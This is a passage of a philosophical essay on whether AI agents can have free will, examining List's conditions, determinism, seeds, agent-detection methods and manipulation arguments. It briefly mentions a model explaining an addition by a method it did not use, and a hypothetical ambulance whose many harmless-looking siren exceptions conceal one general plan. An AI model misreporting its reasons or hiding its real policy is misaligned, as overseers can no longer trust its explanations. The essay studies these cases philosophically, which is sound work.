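List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, agrees that it must really be possible for an agent to act differently. For him, it isn't enough that the agent would have succeeded if it had tried, because someone with a deep obsession might be incapable of trying. He says Taylor and Dennett's use of similar worlds may seem "somewhat ad hoc", and instead proposes choosing the relevant alternatives by describing the agent in less detail.

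A *microstate* here is a complete physical description of a system. For a program, it is the exact contents of its memory and inputs. A *macrostate* describes the same system by its beliefs, goals and large-scale surroundings. A microstate fixes the macrostate, but many microstates can have the same macrostate, just as many arrangements of air molecules give a room the same temperature.

Take the robot whose network learned from delivery records, and suppose that the best description of its behaviour says that it forms a belief about the short street and prefers quick, quiet routes. To keep the example small, suppose also that it can be in only four microstates when it reaches the corner:

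| Microstate | Macrostate | Action |
|---|---|---|
| *m*₁ | believes the short street is fairly busy | long route |
| *m*₂ | believes the short street is fairly busy | short route |
| *m*₃ | believes the short street is empty | short route |
| *m*₄ | believes the short street is empty | short route |

The robot is in microstate *m*₁ and takes the long route. The system is deterministic because every microstate leads to exactly one action, so the short route is impossible given *m*₁. But the macrostate "fairly busy" is also compatible with *m*₂, which leads to the short route. Both routes are therefore possible given only what the robot believes and wants. In List's terms, an action is *agentially possible* at a time if the agent performs it in some possible history whose macrostates match the actual ones up to that time.

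Leaving out detail does not always produce alternatives. If the robot believes that the street is empty, both of the microstates that fit this belief lead to the short route, so at this level too it can do only one thing. List accepts that determinism at the level of psychology would threaten free will, and this counts against the original delivery robot. It believes that there are 41 pedestrians on one street and 3 on the other, and its goal is the lower total. Together, these beliefs and this goal settle its route. We would leave out part of what the robot believes, not just the electronics, if we said only that it believes the short street is crowded, though both routes might then look open.

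List argues that we should hold the macrostate fixed when we ask what an agent can do. He draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can", which says that the word always means "can, in view of" something. We can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of our money. When somebody asks whether Brutus could have refrained from murdering Caesar, List thinks the question is about Brutus's capacities as an agent, not about the full physical history of the world up to the stabbing. He adds that decision theory and game theory, which scientists use to explain what people do, describe agents as having several possible actions. He thinks we should take our best theories literally about this, as we do about electrons.

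### A language model with a known seed

Language models provide a more realistic case. A model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a separate routine then picks one. Suppose a travel assistant based on such a model is about to book either the early or the late train, and it gives "early" a probability of 0.6 and "late" 0.4. The routine generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks "early" if the number is below 0.6 and "late" otherwise. A starting value called the *seed* determines every number the routine generates. The builder knows the seed and has worked out that the next number will be 0.73, so she knows the assistant will book the late train.

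The microstate includes the seed and allows only the late train. But the seed isn't one of the model's beliefs or goals, so if it is appropriate to describe the model as an agent at all, its macrostate leaves both trains open. By List's definition, the assistant could have booked the early train.

This looks more like a spin of Turing's roulette wheel than a choice. List considers a similar objection, that if the agent's state leaves several actions open, whichever one it takes is a fluke. He answers that an action can be possible for an agent without being rational for it. This answer works for Luther, who could have recanted but did what his reasons supported. But if the traveller has a meeting at nine and the assistant knows it, only the early train makes sense, and the seed has made the assistant book the wrong one. The random draw gives the assistant a second possible action, but no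 better control over what it does.

The builder can also stop the routine from drawing numbers, so that it always prints the more likely word. The assistant then books the early train whenever its probability for "early" is above 0.5. If the macrostate includes the probabilities, the assistant has no alternative. If the macrostate says only that the assistant believes there is a meeting at nine and wants the traveller to be on time, another microstate that fits this description might give "early" a probability of 0.45, and the assistant would book the late train. List says that our best theory of agency should determine what goes into the macrostate. For people, he can appeal to psychology and decision theory, but it is much less clear which theory to use for a language model.

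### Whether the alternatives are only ignorance

The builder may say that the early train was "possible" only for people who didn't know the seed. If a friend has hidden a coin under one of two cups, it could be under either as far as we know, but it is in fact under only one. Similarly, the passer-by would think the assistant could book either train because she lacks information the builder has.

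List replies that possibility depends on the level of description, not on the observer. The builder's knowledge of the seed does not change the assistant's beliefs or goals, so the macrostate is the same whether or not people know the seed. The builder can consistently say that only the late train was possible given the seed, and that either train was possible given what the assistant believed and wanted.

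One of Kratzer's distinctions, between two uses of "can", supports him. "The burglar can be brown-haired or black-haired" expresses the speaker's ignorance, so a witness who saw the burglar would not say it. "We can fly to Paris or take the train" describes the options open to us. A travel agent who knows that we have bought train tickets can still say that we can do either, because knowing what we will do doesn't make the flights unavailable.

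The two kinds of possibility also differ in the example of the four microstates. Suppose the robot believes that the short street is empty. A passer-by who doesn't know this may think that the robot could take either route, but by List's definition only the short route is possible. If "agentially possible" just meant that an observer couldn't rule something out, another route would also be possible for the robot because the passer-by doesn't know what it believes.

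Someone who doesn't need the macrostate may still ask why it should matter. List defends the psychological level partly on the grounds that predicting even basic human interactions from physics or neuroscience seems completely infeasible. That difficulty depends on who is predicting, and a builder with a small program and a fast computer may not face it. List replies that even a successful reduction of psychology to physics would not automatically remove the alternatives. They would disappear only if we stopped using psychological descriptions altogether, because, in his view, explaining where a higher-level phenomenon comes from does not abolish it. So to refute him, the builder would have to show that she can explain what the assistant does without referring to its beliefs and goals, and knowing the seed is not enough to show this.

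### The incompatibilist's rejoinder

An incompatibilist can accept all of this and still deny that the assistant had a choice. She claims that an action is open to an agent only if the agent could perform it given the actual past and the laws of nature. *No Easy Compatibilism* describes the past and the laws as plausibly fixed, and says that many philosophers think denying either would have unacceptable consequences. The seed was part of the actual past. The assistant could have booked the early train only if the seed had been different, and nothing it believed or wanted could have changed the seed.

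In the table, the short route is possible for the robot in *m*₁ only because a robot in *m*₂ would take it, and the robot was not in *m*₂. This looks much like Taylor and Dennett's appeal to similar situations, where situations count as similar if they share a macrostate. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, makes the related complaint that List is still committed to the hypothetical kind of possibility he wanted to avoid. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses assumptions he attributes to List to build a probabilistic model in which physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

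Critics also argue that microscopic facts sometimes affect what an agent can do. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* makes this point with an example called the "atomic slit case." In a simpler case, a robot's steering has a crack too small for any sensor to detect, and the crack will jam the wheels if the robot tries to turn into the short street. The crack changes none of the robot's beliefs or goals. The robot has the same macrostate as an undamaged one that could go either way, yet surely it can't take the short street.

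In a footnote, List considers adding a condition to his definition that would handle this case. Under the amended definition, an agent is able to do something only if the action is agentially possible and the agent would succeed if it tried. The robot with the crack would try and fail. The travel assistant meets the added condition, because if it tried to book the early train, the booking would go through. The incompatibilist will ask why a crack should take away an alternative when a seed does not, since both are tiny physical facts that determine what happens. A compatibilist can answer that the crack would defeat the robot's attempt, whereas the seed only determines which booking the assistant attempts. But if only one attempt was ever possible, the incompatibilist will still say that the assistant had no alternative.

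The remaining disagreement is about what free will requires, not how the program works. List has shown that even if only one microscopic future was possible, it doesn't follow that only one action was possible for the agent, unless we also assume that an agent can do only what the microscopic facts allow. Incompatibilists make this assumption because they think freedom depends on what can happen given all the facts. Their requirement is as hard for people to meet as it is for machines.

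### Alternatives for the weather

If leaving out detail is enough to create alternatives, the weather has them too. A weather map gives the temperature, pressure and wind at a limited number of places. Many arrangements of air molecules fit the same map, and some may lead to rain on Thursday while others lead to sunshine. Both outcomes are therefore possible at the level of the map, even if every molecule obeys deterministic laws.

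List has to accept that the weather has several possible futures in much the sense that a person does. He says in his paper on AI that determinism at a fine level can coexist with indeterminism at a coarser one in any system that we can describe at different levels. In the earlier paper, he compares his model to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how chance can appear in a world of deterministic particles.

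He can deny that these futures are options *for* the weather, because his theory of free will applies only to intentional agents. In an intentional explanation, the agent has several options, evaluates them in light of its goals, and chooses one on that basis. Meteorologists can explain rain without attributing options, goals or choices to the weather.

This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the argument from levels only removes an objection to free will in deterministic machines. It gives us no reason to think that any particular machine has free will. The assistant's 0.6 and 0.4 are no more evidence of choice than a forecast of a 60 percent chance of rain, unless the assistant also compares the trains as ways of achieving something. The builder can look for signs of such a comparison by adding an option, which List notes can change what we should expect an agent to do even if the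 agent never takes it. She could offer a third train that is slower and more expensive than the late one, and see whether the assistant's probabilities for the other two change. If they do, she can look inside the model to find out whether the change came from comparing the trains or merely from the extra words in the prompt.

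## Free will as the best explanation: List's three conditions

List judges both machines and the weather by what it takes to explain their behaviour. On his account, a machine has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does.

### The checklist

List sets three conditions and assumes that together they are necessary and sufficient:

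1. *Intentional agency.* The system pursues goals, guided by states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities.* The system has different courses of action to choose from.
3. *Causal control.* The system's beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of several such states. He defines both without mentioning feelings or brains. He thinks corporations arguably meet the conditions too, since economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit.

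The three conditions follow the way we already judge people. A judge holds someone responsible for a crime he planned but not for harm he causes while sleepwalking. She asks whether he was acting on his intentions and could have refrained, not whether he could have broken the laws of nature or whether he controlled everything that shaped his character.

For List, anything that meets the first condition will normally meet the second. A political scientist who explains a vote by the voter's preferences has to assume that the voter could have picked another party. Even a plain "why" question often presupposes options. When investigators ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, they want to know why it drove on *rather than* stopping. (List's answer to the worry that deterministic software has only one option is his argument from levels of description.)

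### Changing the goal and watching the action

The third condition is the easiest to test. List says that a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the agent did not have that mental state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that mental state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

List gives the example of a committee member who raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. She would not have raised it without that intention, but given the intention, she would still have raised it if she had been sitting in another chair with slightly different neurons firing.

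An engineer can check both counterfactuals on the travel assistant that books trains. Suppose the early train costs £60 and arrives at 8:30, while the late one costs £35 and arrives at 9:40. The assistant's goal is to get the traveller to a nine o'clock meeting, and it books the early train. For the first counterfactual, the engineer changes the goal to spending as little as possible, keeps everything else the same, and runs the assistant 100 times. If it now books the late train in 97 runs, the original booking depended on the goal. For the second, she restores the goal and varies things that shouldn't matter, such as the traveller's name, the random seed and the order of the trains on the list. If the assistant still books the early train in 95 runs out of 100, the goal has much the same effect across similar circumstances. An assistant that always booked the first train on the list would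 fail both checks.

A language model receives its goal as words, so the engineer can't change the goal without changing the prompt, and the assistant may be reacting to the word "meeting" without aiming at anything. To test this, she can add a sentence to the original prompt saying that the meeting is off and the traveller would now like the cheaper train. An assistant that reacts only to the word will still book the early train. If she can also find the features inside the network that represent the meeting, she can suppress them directly, as researchers at Anthropic did with the rhyme their model had planned. The builder's access therefore helps her *establish* causal control, if the system has it.

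But a thermostat also passes these checks. If it is set to 21 degrees and the room is at 18, it turns the heating on. If someone turns the dial down to 15, the heating goes off. If the dial stays at 21, the heating comes on at any room temperature between 16 and 20. The delivery robot also passes, because changing the 0.2 to zero would send it down the short street. The checks show that a setting controls the behaviour, but we still need a reason to call the setting a goal.

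### Why List withholds free will from a thermostat and a chess computer

List holds that we should attribute free will to a system only if viewing it as a choice-making agent is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. A thermostat fails this test because we can explain its behaviour more simply by its temperature-sensitive switch. List concludes that if we say a thermostat has beliefs and makes choices, we credit it with richer capacities than it plausibly has.

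He reaches the same verdict on a chess computer that considers every legal move and picks the one that scores best on some objective function. List points out that we can also describe the computer without mentioning options or goals, as a deterministic system whose states are board positions, with a rule that assigns to each position the one that follows it. To him, this description seems to explain the computer's behaviour equally well.

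The chess verdict is much less secure than the one on the thermostat. It requires a rule that takes each position to the next. Written out case by case, the rule would be impossibly long. The obvious way to shorten it is to write "go to the position that scores highest on the objective function", but that brings back the comparison of moves. List concedes in a footnote that one might argue this has not really eliminated the choice. That argument looks right, because a good explanation of why the program took the rook rather than the pawn will mention what it was comparing.

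In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2023), a precursor of List's paper, Maier is more willing than List to attribute free will to game-playing programs. He takes his definition from decision theory, saying that an agent has free will if and only if it faces choices among several options and makes choices that take effect. He argues that dolphins meet this definition, since a dolphin can take various routes to the same place and which one it takes is up to the dolphin. He makes the same kind of case for AlphaZero, Google's program for chess, Go and other games. It appears to have a range of moves and to choose among them, and Maier finds no good argument that this appearance is misleading.

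List accepts the objection that a programmed system has no options when it is applied to a calculator, which is not free to answer anything but 8 when someone enters 4 + 4. But AlphaZero relies on neural networks that learned their patterns from training. If we stretch the word "programmed" to cover these networks, it probably covers human brains too.

Maier insists that a description in terms of choices must be true, not just useful, because we can usefully model marionettes and drones this way although they aren't agents. The requirement is sensible, but his argument for AlphaZero begins with how the program appears to us, and a marionette can also appear to choose until we see its strings. To know whether AlphaZero is different, someone has to look at how it picks a move, and its builders are best placed to do that.

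### Agents that run on language models

List remarks that more and more AI systems seem to warrant being called agents, but he doesn't claim that any current system has free will. Martela (2025) does claim this in *Artificial intelligence and free will*. He discusses agents that combine a language model with units for memory, planning and execution. These agents set their own goals, break them into concrete plans and adjust their tactics to what they sense.

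Martela's study examined two agents, according to Aalto University's press release *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. One is Voyager, which plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. The other is "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela applied List's three conditions and concluded that both agents seem to meet them. His reason, quoted in The Debrief, is that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand how these agents work and predict what they do.

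Spitenik can illustrate how the conditions apply, but it can't provide evidence that any machine meets them, since nobody can experiment on a fictional drone. Voyager is better evidence because people can change its goal and watch what happens. Suppose such an agent sets itself the goal of making an iron pickaxe and stores its plans in English. An engineer who wants to predict its next move can open its memory and read that it still needs two pieces of iron. She has an advantage over someone who only watches the screen, but that advantage comes from knowing the agent's goal. She would need to delete the note about the iron to find out whether the plan directs the agent's movements.

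Martela says that these agents have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from "physical free will". List agrees with the general approach but would drop the word "functional" because it may suggest a lesser kind of free will. In his view, free will belongs entirely to the level of agents, so there is no physical kind for a machine to lack. Whether he is right depends on his larger theory. An incompatibilist thinks that physics does bear on whether an agent is free, so she has a reason to keep Martela's distinction.

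Some of List's critics want a stronger kind of free will, which doesn't depend on physics either. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List's conditions are necessary but give us only "functional autonomy". It says strong free will would also require an agent to revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values. According to the paper, this takes consciousness and the emotions that P. F. Strawson emphasised, such as resentment, and current AI systems have neither. The travel assistant doesn't switch its goal from punctuality to thrift by itself; the engineer has to do it. But showing that a system can't revise its goals without feeling resentment would take a separate argument.

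Many language models also do nothing until somebody types a prompt. The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that we should regard such machines as partners in collaborations that people initiate, supervise and manage. List replies that he attributes free will to a system only while it is choosing. Between prompts its agency may be dormant, like that of a hibernating animal. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for months and has to evaluate threats that nobody defined in advance.

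The reply is more convincing about initiation than about supervision. The woman who turned down a job in another city made her own decision, even though she would have had nothing to decide that day if the company hadn't written to her. But if a clerk reviews the assistant's suggestions and picks the train, the clerk makes the choice.

### Whether the agent has beliefs

All this assumes that a language model's actions depend on its beliefs and goals, but sceptics deny that it has any. A model may give inconsistent answers to different users, or to one user who rephrases the question, and critics have called such models "stochastic parrots" because their outputs merely fit the statistics of text. If no stable state inside the model functions as a belief, the model fails List's first condition.

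*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) provides some evidence for the sceptics. In one experiment, AI agents analysed medical data to find out whether an exposure affected the incidence of a disease. The exposure was a vaccine, alcohol or simply "exposure X", and the agents had to decide which variables to include. With the original instructions, the language model GLM-5.2 concluded that there was an effect in 12 percent of the vaccine runs. The figure rose to 28 percent when the researchers specified that they wanted the total causal effect, and to 46 percent when they also explained that follow-up visits and medication use were measured after the exposure. (Adjusting for what happens after an exposure can hide part of the exposure's effect.) The evidence was the same throughout, and the added guidance moved the vaccine results towards those for alcohol and exposure X.

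An agent whose conclusion changes this much while the evidence stays the same does not seem to have a settled belief about what the data show, but it may have a different belief that is quite stable. A model that starts from the view that vaccines are safe could be more willing to choose an analysis in which the harm disappears, as a person with the same view might. Its conclusions would then vary with the instructions because of something it believes. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether this explanation is right, but they aren't straightforward evidence against belief.

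These tests also depend on which system the researchers are testing. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) studies how wording affects models' decisions. Each trial was a single request in a new session, with no memory of earlier trials, and the paper notes that this isolation amplifies framing effects. This is a reasonable way to study a bare model, but Martela's claim is about a model with a memory attached. To test the travel assistant for a stable belief, the engineer could tell it on Monday that the 7:40 no longer runs, then ask it on Thursday, in different words, to arrange a trip and see whether it avoids the 7:40.

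List relies here on "Still no lie detector for language models", a 2025 paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. They consider it "a very live possibility" that language models have beliefs. Training rewards only the prediction of text, but representing the world accurately might well help a model to predict, so belief-like states could arise as a by-product. They regard the question as largely empirical. The existing evidence suggests that the answer differs from subject to subject. The 2023 study that found "space neurons" reported that the models' representations of locations were robust to changes in the prompt, whereas GLM-5.2's verdict on the vaccine changed with the prompt. An agent could therefore meet List's first condition when it plans a journey and fail it when it reads a medical table. List allows that judgments of free will may come in degrees.

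### For whom the other explanation must be infeasible

According to List, if an AI system is so complex that non-intentional explanations are "practically infeasible", we can attribute free will to it as we do to people. But whether an explanation is feasible depends on who is giving it, and the builder may be able to give one that nobody else can.

If a mechanical explanation only has to be infeasible for the passer-by, even a thermostat has free will when the people around it have never heard of thermostats. If it has to be infeasible for the engineer, the trained delivery robot loses its free will once the engineer works out how it picks its routes. The Lovelace Test has the same problem. If it has to be infeasible for an observer with complete data and unlimited computing power, nothing we know of has free will, including the woman who turned down the job.

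Dennett's version of the test has particular trouble with this. In a 2009 essay that List quotes, Dennett wrote that anything we can "usefully and voluminously" predict from the intentional stance is *by definition* an intentional system. If a system is an agent because the intentional stance is useful, its builder can fairly ask who finds it useful. List, a realist, treats the success of an intentional explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that its owner can drive but isn't what her ability consists of. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he defends human free will with an "indispensability argument", which fits his view that we should take our best theories literally.

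On the realist view, the robot has the same capacities in July as it had in May. The engineer's discovery changes only the evidence for them, which becomes stronger if she has found that the robot responds to the crowd and weaker if she has found that it follows a learned timetable.

The builder may still object that once she knows the whole mechanism, she no longer needs goals to explain what the robot does. This would be a serious problem for List's 2024 draft, where the test was whether viewing the system as an agent is "explanatorily indispensable". The 2025 version requires only good explanatory reasons for that view, and the builder may have those even if she could manage without it. With a fast enough computer, she can calculate the robot's next turn from millions of numerical settings. But she may also want to know what would have to be different for the robot to take the short street.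 Changing any one setting would usually do nothing, while lowering the robot's estimate of the crowd would change the turn. List borrows the philosopher John Campbell's term "control variable" for something whose changes lead to systematic changes in the outcome. The crowd estimate is a control variable in this sense, and the individual settings are not, however fast the builder's computer is.

So List would do better to drop the word "infeasible". The test should be whether the variables that control the system's behaviour are its beliefs and goals, which doesn't depend on who is asking. In a thermostat, the control variable is the position of a dial on a switch. Calling this position a desire adds nothing to the simpler explanation.

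### Putting numbers on the comparison

"Clearly superior" is still vague. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made it precise for a simple case, in which an observer sees a sequence of inputs and outputs and has to decide what produced them. A *device* in their sense follows a rule that assigns responses to inputs. An *agent* does whatever best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal weight. If D is the probability of the observed behaviour according to all the device descriptions together, and A is its probability according to all the agent descriptions, then by Bayes' rule

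P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle responds only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. As an agent, it is trying to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the lower number marks the better description:

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
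|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a detour | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means the behaviour is about 940 times as probable if the triangle is an agent. There are only four possible goals, and one of them predicts this path almost perfectly, whereas very few of the trillions of possible reaction rules would lead to the balloon. The agent description also explained the detour better, even though the detour took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough.

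Orseau and his colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. This fits List's verdict. But they think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward a network that plays Go, even if it only reacts to the board and doesn't search ahead, because a mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers, while its goal of winning is easy to state. Their view is closer to Maier's view of AlphaZero than to List's view of the chess computer.

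The result also depends on what the observer assumes. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Lower scores are better, and if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, the device explanation scored 64.49, well ahead of the agent explanation at 92.14. If the observer allowed goals to change, the agent explanation's score fell to 30.30. Orseau and his colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call the probability subjective. They suggest it could also take account of the observer's computing power.

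Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer with unlimited computing power, who weights each description by its length in computer code and ignores how long the code takes to run. For this observer, an agent description can save only a fixed amount of code, because she can always describe an agent as a device by writing one general planning program and adding the agent's goal to it. But a device made of a planner and a goal is itself an agent, so she is still explaining its behaviour by a goal, much as the rule for the chess computer still contained the objective function.

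The method uses only behaviour, and this limitation matters to the builder. In these experiments, the experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves. A triangle that heads straight for the balloon scores as an agent even if the goal belongs to a person who knows they are steering it, like the man in the office who drives the delivery robot by its camera.

### Where one system ends and another begins

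Whether the steered triangle counts as an agent depends on whether we include the person at the controls. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to its inputs. They argue that we can't establish any of these properties without first making a similar choice, which the system's behaviour doesn't determine. They call the whole set of choices a *reference frame*.

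Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causal variables we include in our model of it. The boundary of a learning program could include its random number generator and its entire neural network, or only the last few layers of the network. The travel assistant's seed lies inside the first boundary and outside the second. Without a further restriction on what counts as a goal, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Whether a system adapts also depends on what we count as a change. The delivery robot adapts if we count any change of route, but if we count only changes in the rule that produces the routes, it never adapts, because the same numbers always give the same turn.

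This describes rather well the disagreement between the passer-by, who sees a robot that adjusts to the street, and the engineer, who sees a fixed function. Knowing the formula doesn't show that the engineer's frame is right, since the passer-by could learn the formula and still count the change of route as adaptation.

Abel and his colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. If this were true in general, List's realism would be hard to defend, because whether a machine had free will would depend on an arbitrary choice. But they offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they leave open how we should select frames. They mention Dennett's idea of choosing whichever frame predicts or explains best, and by this standard some frames are worse than others. If we draw the boundary around the triangle alone and assume it wants the balloon, we will expect it to keep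 going when the experimenter leaves for lunch. A builder who knows about the experimenter can draw a better boundary. In some cases two frames will still do equally well, and List may then have to say that there is no fact of the matter.

List himself treats the whole AI system as the agent. He finds it counterintuitive that a smartphone could acquire free will by running an app, and says the phone only implements the agent, as a brain implements a person.

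### When the builder can see the reasons

List's remark about infeasibility suggests that machines become candidates for free will as they become harder to understand. John Hooker holds nearly the opposite view in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018). He imagines owning a robot that does the housework, and knowing its programming so well that he could deduce what it will do in any situation. One day it doesn't wash the dishes. When he asks why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and that a mechanic has advised it to stay away from water until it has a rustproof coating. Hooker says that if he can routinely deal with the robot in this way, he can rationally regard it as an agent, even though he fully understands its mechanism.

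For him, an action is behaviour that can be explained both by its causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by its causes. The reasons needn't be good, but we have to be able to discern them, so a machine must be transparent to some degree before we can attribute agency to it. In the published version of the paper, Hooker and Kim (2019) call transparency an essential characteristic of an autonomous machine. They add that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it, so a robot that runs on such a network must also generate reasons.

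On this view, the case for agency is weaker for a network that nobody can interpret than for one whose builder has found out what it responds to. Despite the remark about infeasibility, List makes the related point that the demand for explainable AI gives engineers a motive to build systems with stable belief-like and goal-like states. If they succeed, they will know that the system acts on its goals because they designed it to.

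Hooker and Kim, however, think that an agent's reasons explain its behaviour only if they are coherent, and that coherent reasons must be ones that everybody could act on at once. Someone who lies merely because it is convenient fails this requirement, since nobody would believe anything if everyone did the same. It follows that the lie is not an autonomous action. This makes it impossible for a machine or a person to do wrong autonomously, which is hard to accept. Their point about transparency doesn't depend on this condition.

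A more practical difficulty is that a robot may state a reason it didn't act on. Anthropic's model described the schoolbook method when explaining an addition it had done another way. One of Hooker and Kim's examples shows how a builder could catch something similar. A self-driving ambulance has thousands of instructions to use its siren for non-emergency trips, each for a particular pair of places at a particular hour. Each instruction looks like a harmless exception, but someone who can read them all will see that they follow from one general plan, to use the siren whenever it saves time, and that this is the ambulance's real reason.

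The owner in Hooker's example could do the same with the housework robot. He could delete the mechanic's warning from its memory, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether it washes the dishes. If it does, the warning was the reason it had stopped, and he knows this better than a guest who has only heard the robot's explanation.

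## Whether a designed choice is the machine's own

The owner of Hooker's housework robot may have found out that it avoids the dishes because of the mechanic's warning. But somebody built the robot to protect its joints, probably so that customers wouldn't return it because of rust. A builder who knows this can accept that the robot has goals and that they control its behaviour, and still insist that the goals and the choices are really hers. This version of the builder's argument rests on the purposes behind the design.

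### Who beat Kasparov

Winograd and Flores held a view like this about language. A person who says "I'll have you there by nine" makes a commitment, and others can blame her if she doesn't keep it. If the travel assistant prints the same sentence, on their view the people who produced the assistant have made the commitment, and the assistant only passes it on. In *Lessons from Terry Winograd*, Buteau quotes their book's warning that interpreting the machine as making commitments conceals "the source of responsibility".

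This makes sense as a claim about promises, since a traveller who misses her meeting should complain to the company. But the company can be bound by the promise without having picked the train. Perhaps nobody there knew she was travelling, or that the 7:40 no longer ran.

Dennett draws a similar distinction about Deep Blue. Its designers wanted it to win and built it to try, but they did not find the moves that beat Kasparov. In a passage that Delarivière discusses, Dennett compares congratulating the designers to congratulating Kasparov's parents and teachers, who may well deserve it, although Kasparov still deserves the credit for his own games. Delarivière concludes that Deep Blue originated its win, but that its capacities are too narrow for moral responsibility.

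He also rejects the assumption that giving one party credit or blame leaves less for the others. If Lee Harvey Oswald tells a friend that he is going to shoot the president, and the friend gives him a gun, the friend becomes responsible for something too, but Oswald is no less responsible. In the same way, the designers can be responsible for building a machine that plays to win, while the machine itself found the winning move.

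But Dennett's reply covers only the machine's means of winning. Kasparov could lose interest in chess and take up something else, while Deep Blue could not consider whether winning was worth pursuing. So the builder can credit the machine with the moves and still claim the aim as her own. Imaginary cases in which somebody gives a *person* his aims can help show whether this makes the choice hers.

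### People made for a purpose

The best-known thought experiment is by the philosopher Alfred Mele, which Gudmunsen (2023) quotes at length in *Artificial Moral Agency*. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe, knows its complete state and its laws, and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary, having worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie has excellent self-control. Suppose the event is that his sister gets his house. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks the matter over, judges that it would be best to give her the house, and does so for that reason.

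Mele's argument has two premises:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely.
2. As far as freedom is concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.

Therefore nobody acts freely in a deterministic universe.

Derk Pereboom gets to the same place with four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He is able to regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and he does not act on an irresistible desire, so he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. The cases differ in what made him reason so selfishly:

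1. Neuroscientists manipulate his reasoning directly while he is making up his mind.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His family and community trained him to reason like this when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom's first premise is that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and his second is that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible. The main difference between the first two, for example, is when the neuroscientists intervene, and Pereboom thinks it doesn't matter whether they do it a few seconds or forty years before the murder. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom's explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four cases. If determinism is true, such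 causes determine everyone's decisions.

Both arguments are attacks on compatibilism, and a builder who thinks that she has free will but her robot doesn't can use only half of each. She needs Mele's first premise, that Ernie isn't free because Diana made him for a purpose. But if determinism is true, the second premise would imply that the builder isn't free either, so she has to reject it and find a difference between being made by Diana and being made in the usual way.

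### The replies and their costs

Michael McKenna distinguishes two ways for a compatibilist to answer. In a *hard-line* reply, the compatibilist accepts that the manipulated person is free. In a *soft-line* reply, the compatibilist denies this and explains what ordinary people have that the manipulated person lacks.

Harry Frankfurt takes the hard line. He says that everybody owes their character to circumstances they didn't control, and that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts." McKenna defends the same line by taking Pereboom's four cases in reverse order. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether the ordinary Plum of Case 4 acts freely, so nobody can assume at the outset that he doesn't. If the four cases are alike, we should be just as undecided about the manipulated Plum of Case 1. McKenna therefore has to show only that Pereboom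 hasn't proved the manipulated Plum unfree, not that he is free.

Another of Mele's cases shows an awkward consequence of this view. Ann is a philosopher who loves working hard. Her colleague Beth has a full and varied life and works less, which annoys the dean. He hires scientists to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm but fully endorses it. If freedom depends only on her present state, Beth now stays late at her desk as freely as Ann does. McKenna himself calls this a "jarring claim".

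Someone who takes the soft line can say that what the scientists did to Beth took away her freedom. But he then has to say which histories take away freedom, and his answer can't include those of ordinary people, whose parents and teachers also shaped them on purpose.

John Martin Fischer takes a soft line on some cases and a hard line on others. According to Gudmunsen, he thinks Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, because the reasoning that leads to the murder is not Plum's own. In Case 2, he thinks the reasoning is Plum's own, even though neuroscientists put it there, and he says the same of Ernie. The distinction has some merit, though it can look arbitrary because the neuroscientists may want the same murder in both cases. One reason for it is that the dean's scientists overrode Beth's values, whereas Diana had no earlier Ernie to override.

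Fischer's position counts against the builder, because she made her robot from parts that had no goals, which puts her in Diana's position rather than the dean's.

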